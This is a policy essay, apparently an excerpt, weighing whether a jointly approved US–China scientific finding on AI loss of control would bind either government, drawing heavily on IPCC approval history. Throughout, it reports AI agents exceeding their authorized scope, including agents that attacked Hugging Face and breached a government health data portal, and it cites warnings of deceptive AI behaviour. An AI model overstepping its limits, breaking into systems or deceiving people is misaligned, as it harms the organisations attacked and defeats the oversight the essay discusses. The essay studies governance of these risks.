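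The International AI Safety Report is the clearest lasting product of the Bletchley summit. The governments there resolved to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks, and the report is the main attempt to do that. By declining to back the 2026 edition, the United States distanced itself from one of the few specific commitments it had made at the summit, with no visible consequences.

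## Whether a jointly approved AI finding would bind either government

No text yet combines evidence on loss of control with the approval of both governments, so judging what one would do requires an invented example. Suppose that American and Chinese scientists draft a short assessment, and that officials from the two governments go through its summary line by line under rules like the IPCC's. One sentence in the draft reads:

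> Advanced AI systems have acted outside their authorized scope in tests (high confidence).

Neither government has proposed this sentence, which is deliberately mild because it describes past behaviour and makes no forecast. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, went further when the panel issued its preliminary report in July 2026. He spoke of "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour" and said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm (UN News, 2026). If the two governments could prevent the mild sentence from having any effect, they could do the same to Bengio's stronger statements.

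### Following the sentence from draft to use

A joint finding would first have to define "authorized scope". If a developer tells an AI agent to stay inside one network and it enters another, the agent has clearly exceeded its scope. But if the developer sets a vague goal and no limits, the developer can claim afterwards that nothing the agent did was out of scope. A strict definition would therefore give companies a reason to write loose instructions.

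The subject of the sentence matters too. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* criticizes the preliminary report for presenting language models as independent operators instead of products. The invented sentence has the same fault, because "AI systems have acted" leaves out the company that trained the system and gave it access to a network. Both governments might prefer that omission, because the finding would not identify anyone for them to regulate.

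A joint finding would also need examples, and the best-known ones are American. One is the July attack on Hugging Face. In another, according to VOA, Australia accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. Washington could object that the evidence reads like a list of American failures and ask for Chinese cases. Beijing could reply that none are on record, and the easiest way to settle the dispute would be to name no cases.

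During line-by-line approval, each delegation could propose changes that the evidence supports:

- Washington asks for "certain advanced systems", because not every system tested went out of bounds.
- Beijing adds "under experimental conditions", because the tests were artificial.
- Both find "outside their authorized scope" too legalistic and settle on "that their developers did not intend".
- One of them objects to "high confidence" because developers ran many of the tests themselves, and the authors lower the rating to medium, as they did for China's objection on bioenergy in Incheon.

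The approved sentence would then read: "Under experimental conditions, certain advanced systems have taken actions that their developers did not intend (medium confidence)." The sentence is still true, so authors with the IPCC's powers would have little basis for refusing it. But ordinary software bugs also cause unintended actions, so readers would no longer learn from the sentence that a system had limits and exceeded them.

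After approval, the United States could reuse its Incheon disclaimer almost word for word. China made no such statement in 2018, but it could more quietly publish a Chinese version with its own terms, as it did with the name of the dialogue. If both language versions were official, each government could quote the one it preferred. Their leaders could then issue a statement that "notes with appreciation the exchange between experts" without mentioning the finding.

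In domestic policy, an American agency could decline to cite the finding, or cite it only when restricting Chinese models. The Chinese government could have a standards committee turn it into voluntary guidance, or use it to justify closer supervision of what AI companies publish. Either government could therefore use the finding without accepting any constraint on itself.

### How approval could still bind

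An approved text can still have influence after a government disclaims it. The 45% figure appeared in the Glasgow decision despite the American disclaimer. Approval might constrain a government by making it embarrassing to contradict the finding, giving domestic critics and regulators a text to use, setting a starting point for later talks, or supplying evidence for a legal rule. The likelihood of these effects differs a good deal between Washington and Beijing.

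The embarrassment of contradicting an approved finding has been a weak constraint in Washington. It did not stop Trump from doubting the 1.5°C summary's opening finding within days of its approval. Elections weaken the constraint further, because a new president can call the approval a predecessor's mistake. In China, the Communist Party sets the official line and state media repeat it, so a spokesman is unlikely to contradict an approved sentence by accident. The same control lets the leadership abandon that line without any Chinese newspaper pointing out the change. Criticism would have to come from abroad, mainly from Washington, and Beijing can dismiss that as hostility. Approval would probably keep Beijing's wording more consistent than Washington's, but the effect is modest.

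An approved sentence would be more useful to American critics of AI companies, though they already have many warnings to cite. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on the risk of people losing control of the technology. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted it and asked how many more such warnings lawmakers needed. Unlike Wang's essay, an approved sentence would have the administration's agreement. A member of Congress could read the sentence out at a hearing and ask an official whether the government still stood by it. The official would presumably answer that approval is not endorsement, but would have to say so in public, perhaps shortly after an incident.

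Companies would anticipate this and lobby while the text was still a draft. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (Hughes, 2025), a study of what a planned body on antimicrobial resistance could learn from the IPCC, describes a precedent. In the IPCC's first two assessment cycles, business and environmental groups could speak during line-by-line approval. Governments restricted this at a 1995 session, where observers saw an American industry group working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations, apparently to delay the proceedings. American AI companies would not need to go through a foreign delegation, because they hold much of the evidence and their own government would have to consult them.

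Nobody in China could campaign openly on such a text, but officials could use it to persuade each other. An official who wanted stricter testing could cite it to superiors worried about slowing Chinese companies down. Its influence would depend on who had negotiated it. Hughes observes that most governments run their IPCC work from environment departments, climate departments or weather offices, and that the office's authority affects how much the rest of the government uses the reports. A finding that China's foreign ministry had negotiated alone might have little influence on the ministries that promote the AI industry, though outsiders would have trouble telling whether it did.

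The evidence that agreed wording helps later talks is thin but mildly encouraging. When Trump and Xi met in May 2026, little further cooperation had followed the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Six months later they reached their wider understanding in Shenzhen. Nobody has shown that this understanding grew out of the 2024 statement, but it is what one would expect if agreed wording gave later negotiators a minimum to build on. Beijing likes to invoke past consensus between leaders and would probably keep quoting an agreed sentence for years. An American administration would discard it more readily, especially if an administration of the other party had negotiated it.

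An agreed starting point would be most useful for the planned incident channel, because a shared definition of acting "outside authorized scope" would give the two governments part of the threshold they need for deciding when to call. The watered-down version would not, because it would also cover ordinary software bugs, and no government wants a call about every one.

The finding could constrain Washington most strongly by being cited in law, but current law offers few occasions to cite it. IPCC reports affected American regulation because the Clean Air Act made regulation depend on a scientific judgment, and Congress has passed no equivalent for AI. Someone harmed by an AI agent could still cite the finding in a lawsuit to argue that the company should have foreseen the harm. State officials might also use it, for instance under California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which counts a model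 evading its developer's control among catastrophic risks.

The federal government, however, can act against an AI model without any agreed finding. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used an export-control directive in June 2026 to force Anthropic to disable two models worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days, and the government imposed and lifted it at its own discretion. Officials who act without a finding do not have to rebut one when they reverse their decision. The Environmental Protection Agency, by contrast, needed a long public proceeding to make its endangerment finding and another to repeal it.

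Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so no litigant could use the finding to force the state to regulate. China's mandatory national standards are a more promising route because they bind companies, and a committee could write a test for out-of-scope behaviour into one. This would constrain Chinese developers, possibly more tightly than anything in American law, but the government could still withdraw the standard. For anyone mainly worried about losing control of AI, binding developers may be more useful than binding the government.

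### Where the climate comparison fails

With only two parties, there would be no majority to isolate an objector, and a chair could only report that the two disagreed. If neither government wanted to "welcome" the finding, no third delegation could force a public debate about it, as the Maldives did in Katowice.

One reply, which seems right, is that two governments can bargain more easily than 195. They can trade concessions directly and finish without waiting for other governments. Each also knows who is responsible if the talks fail, which was not so in Katowice. But easier bargaining puts the finding's content at risk. Because the AI dialogue is tied to the trade talks, a negotiator could give up a confidence rating in exchange for a concession on tariffs.

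Another reply is that a leader's signature would make up for the missing majority. Xi's signature would carry great weight inside China, where officials treat his words as instructions. Trump's would matter too, because it would show that he accepted what his delegation had approved, but it would do less to bind his successor.

A finding on AI would also concern the two governments' own companies and armed forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries. Any assessment of whether AI systems stay within their limits would bear on such plans, and neither side will share its test results. The UN panel avoids this problem by covering only civilian AI. A bilateral text could do the same, but it would then exclude the systems whose failure might do the most damage.

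The climate precedent offers some encouragement for a joint AI finding. In 2014 and 2018, governments fought hardest over who had caused climate change and who should pay, while findings on the physical climate came through largely intact. A finding on how AI systems behave in tests is closer to those physical findings. Neither government gains from agents it can't control, and the two have no equivalent of a carbon budget to divide. Disputes would start if the text identified whose systems had misbehaved, an issue roughly comparable to historical emissions in climate talks.

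Evidence on AI also goes out of date much faster than evidence on climate. The 1.5°C report took 18 months to write, and governments could still use its main figures three years later. In 18 months, an AI developer may replace its models several times. According to the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*, a guide to reports on AI, the UN panel's headline finding includes a warning that evidence may reach policymakers too late to act on. By the time Washington and Beijing approved a sentence about a fault in particular models, both could say that the models were obsolete and the fault had been repaired.

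Some sentences in a joint finding would stay accurate longer than others. "Systems have acted outside their authorized scope" will remain true whatever later models do, though it may come to understate the problem. The reference to tests already understates it, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face began in an exercise and broke into a real company. A judgment that existing systems lack some dangerous ability could become false within months of approval. Unfortunately, the sentences that last are mostly the ones that constrain governments least, since a record of past incidents does not show how likely the next one is.

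### The argument over an "IPCC for AI"

Researchers have debated for several years whether the world needs an equivalent of the IPCC for AI, and whether governments should approve its text. They usually have a UN body in mind, so some of their arguments apply better than others to a bilateral US–China finding.

Supporters of government approval mostly rely on the ownership argument. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, recommended that the UN involve member states deeply, as the IPCC does, and considered the process of reaching consensus politically valuable in itself. Geden (2025) likewise sees part of the IPCC's value in the discussions behind its reports, including the approval of summaries. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a large machine learning conference take on the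 task, but it also draws on the IPCC's practice of involving governments to secure their support while protecting the scientists' independence.

These authors mostly infer the benefit from the IPCC's prominence. The American and Chinese record on climate only weakly supports this, since both governments approved summary after summary but acted mainly for other reasons. Hughes argues more cautiously that reviewing and approving text builds competence and a sense of ownership inside a government, and that the effect depends on how much the government invests in the work. This could well apply to AI, where few officials understand the systems. But a government could get much of that benefit from reviewing drafts, without a veto over individual sentences.

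Tucker and colleagues call line-by-line approval of the summary the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem" and complain that it is unclear whether states will filter the UN panel's reports in a similar way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of an expert workshop, warns that consensus exposes the IPCC to pressure from governments that benefit from low risk estimates. It predicts the same pressure in AI, because developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to give low estimates of their systems' risks.

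The workshop paper also states that the IPCC has historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. This is weaker evidence of government interference than it sounds, because a cautious summary can fall below the upper end of a range without any government interfering, and the documented cuts mostly concern responsibility and policy. The point about incentives is more convincing, and it applies even more strongly to a text that only the two leading AI powers approve. On climate, low-lying island states had a strong interest in high estimates and defended the authors' text, but no government would play that role between Washington and Beijing.

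Scientists can also smooth over disagreement, which is a problem for critics of government approval. The UN panel wrote its preliminary report without such approval, and Tucker and colleagues still find in it a "smoothed broad consensus" that hides where the 40 experts differ. They add that the panel relies heavily on evidence from developers even though it warns that developers assess their own systems. Keeping governments out does not solve either problem. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, notes that four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies.

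Oweke, who had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says that developing countries wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries fervently opposed any such channel, so the panel must write its own rules. The Global Dialogue, where governments discuss the panel's reports, closes with a summary by its co-chairs. The Hariri Foundation considers this the most important thing to understand about the Dialogue's leverage, because governments negotiate no text there. They therefore cannot weaken the wording, but they also make no commitments.

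Several proposals try to get the benefits of both approaches. Pouget and colleagues suggested two separate reports: a broad one that governments help to write over several years, and an annual one by independent scientists on the risks of advanced AI. They thought governments would be especially likely to politicize estimates of the probability of future scenarios. For Washington and Beijing, this suggests approving a few factual sentences from an independent report and leaving the forecasts to its authors. United Nations University (2025) asks for outputs that are independent and avoid prescribing policy, yet apply directly to decisions. This is sensible, but the conflict remains because governments will want to control sentences that apply directly to decisions.

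### Measures that might make approval count

The two governments could change the procedure so that approval commits them to more. Each measure below addresses a problem that arose in 2018 or soon after, but also gives the governments a reason to approve less.

To avoid a dispute like the one in Katowice, the two governments could agree beforehand how their leaders will receive the text, for example by promising to "welcome" whatever their officials approve. Two weaker versions of this arrangement already exist. The global stocktake takes IPCC reports as a formal input, so parties no longer have to decide each time whether the reports belong in the process. Hughes wants accountability of this kind built into both the scientific body and the negotiations that use its work. The second example is the UN committee on atomic radiation. Pouget and colleagues explain that governments review its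 drafts but do not approve them, and that the General Assembly then reinforces the reports' standing by acknowledging them in resolutions.

Agreeing in advance to welcome the summary would make it less specific. A delegation that knows its president must welcome the summary will treat every line as a presidential statement and will push to remove the more specific lines first. No one could enforce the promise if a new president refused to keep it. But that president would be breaking an explicit undertaking, which none of the four objectors in Katowice had to do.

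Limiting disclaimers would address the problem of sweeping statements like the one the United States made in Incheon. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) offers a useful model. It proposes a council of 40 member states that would approve the panel's annual report, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, which the proposal compares to the reservations that countries attach to individual paragraphs of a treaty.

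The two-thirds voting rule would be useless between two governments, since both would have to agree. The footnote and default rules would still work. If the experts' wording stood unless both governments agreed to change it, neither could get a sentence deleted by stalling, which is how the emissions figures were removed in 2014. A government that disliked the sentence on authorized scope could object only in a footnote on the same page, stating what it disputed and why, and could not add a general disclaimer.

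Neither government is likely to accept this default for a text that carries its name. If they kept the veto and banned only disclaimers, they would block more sentences, because they could no longer approve a sentence and disown it later. A complete ban would also be unenforceable, because no rule can stop a State Department spokesman from answering a reporter. Of the measures considered here, the footnote probably removes the least content, since it shows readers where the governments disagree and leaves the finding in place.

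If leaders signed the text themselves, a president would find it harder to ridicule what his own delegates had approved, as Trump could in October 2018. But leaders sign short documents in general language. Even the 2021 Glasgow declaration, which the two governments issued without their presidents' signatures, named an IPCC report but none of its findings. Negotiators would probably cut confidence ratings and definitions before a summit. The talks would also depend on the summit calendar and on the leaders' other disputes at the time.

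Another weakness of the 1.5°C summary's approval was that it required no action from anyone. The two governments could avoid this by tying a finding to a specific step. They could agree that, once they approve the sentence on authorized scope, each will require its developers to report any test in which a system exceeds its limits. They need such a rule for the incident channel anyway. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) takes conditional commitments much further and recommends a conditional AI safety treaty.

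Naming a step that the finding would trigger would bind the two governments more than any verb they used to accept it. It would also give officials a reason to avoid the finding, as when the Bush White House left the Environmental Protection Agency's email unopened. Delegates would dispute the evidence when their real objection was to the reporting rule, and scientists would come under pressure to reach findings that suited the bargain. A modest step would reduce these problems, because few delegations would fight for days over a finding that led only to more reporting, while many would if it meant halting a training run.

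Scheduled renewal would address two problems. AI evidence goes out of date quickly, and a government can block later references to an approved finding, as Saudi Arabia did in 2019 when it kept the IPCC from referring to its own earlier report. A fixed date would require each government to renew the sentence, update it or publicly refuse. A new American administration would also have to make that decision, rather than letting its predecessor's text lapse in silence. Morse and colleagues recommend an annual report, with experts in each field updating their own findings every six months. Something close to that pace seems necessary, though even the IPCC's members have struggled to agree on dates for reports that take years.

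At each renewal, either government could also contest the text, as Saudi Arabia did in Bonn. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing that the old sentence stands until both accept a new one. A deadlock would then leave the old sentence in place, which is better than having none, but that sentence might describe models that nobody uses any more.

The measures also conflict with each other. A reporting rule needs an exact definition of "authorized scope", but definitions tend to be cut from a text that leaders will sign. The two governments could separate the measures by having officials approve the sentence and its footnotes, and having leaders sign one page that refers to the sentence by number and sets the date for renewing it. If they applied every measure to the same text, they might agree to say only that AI systems can behave in unexpected ways, which neither would ever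 have reason to deny.
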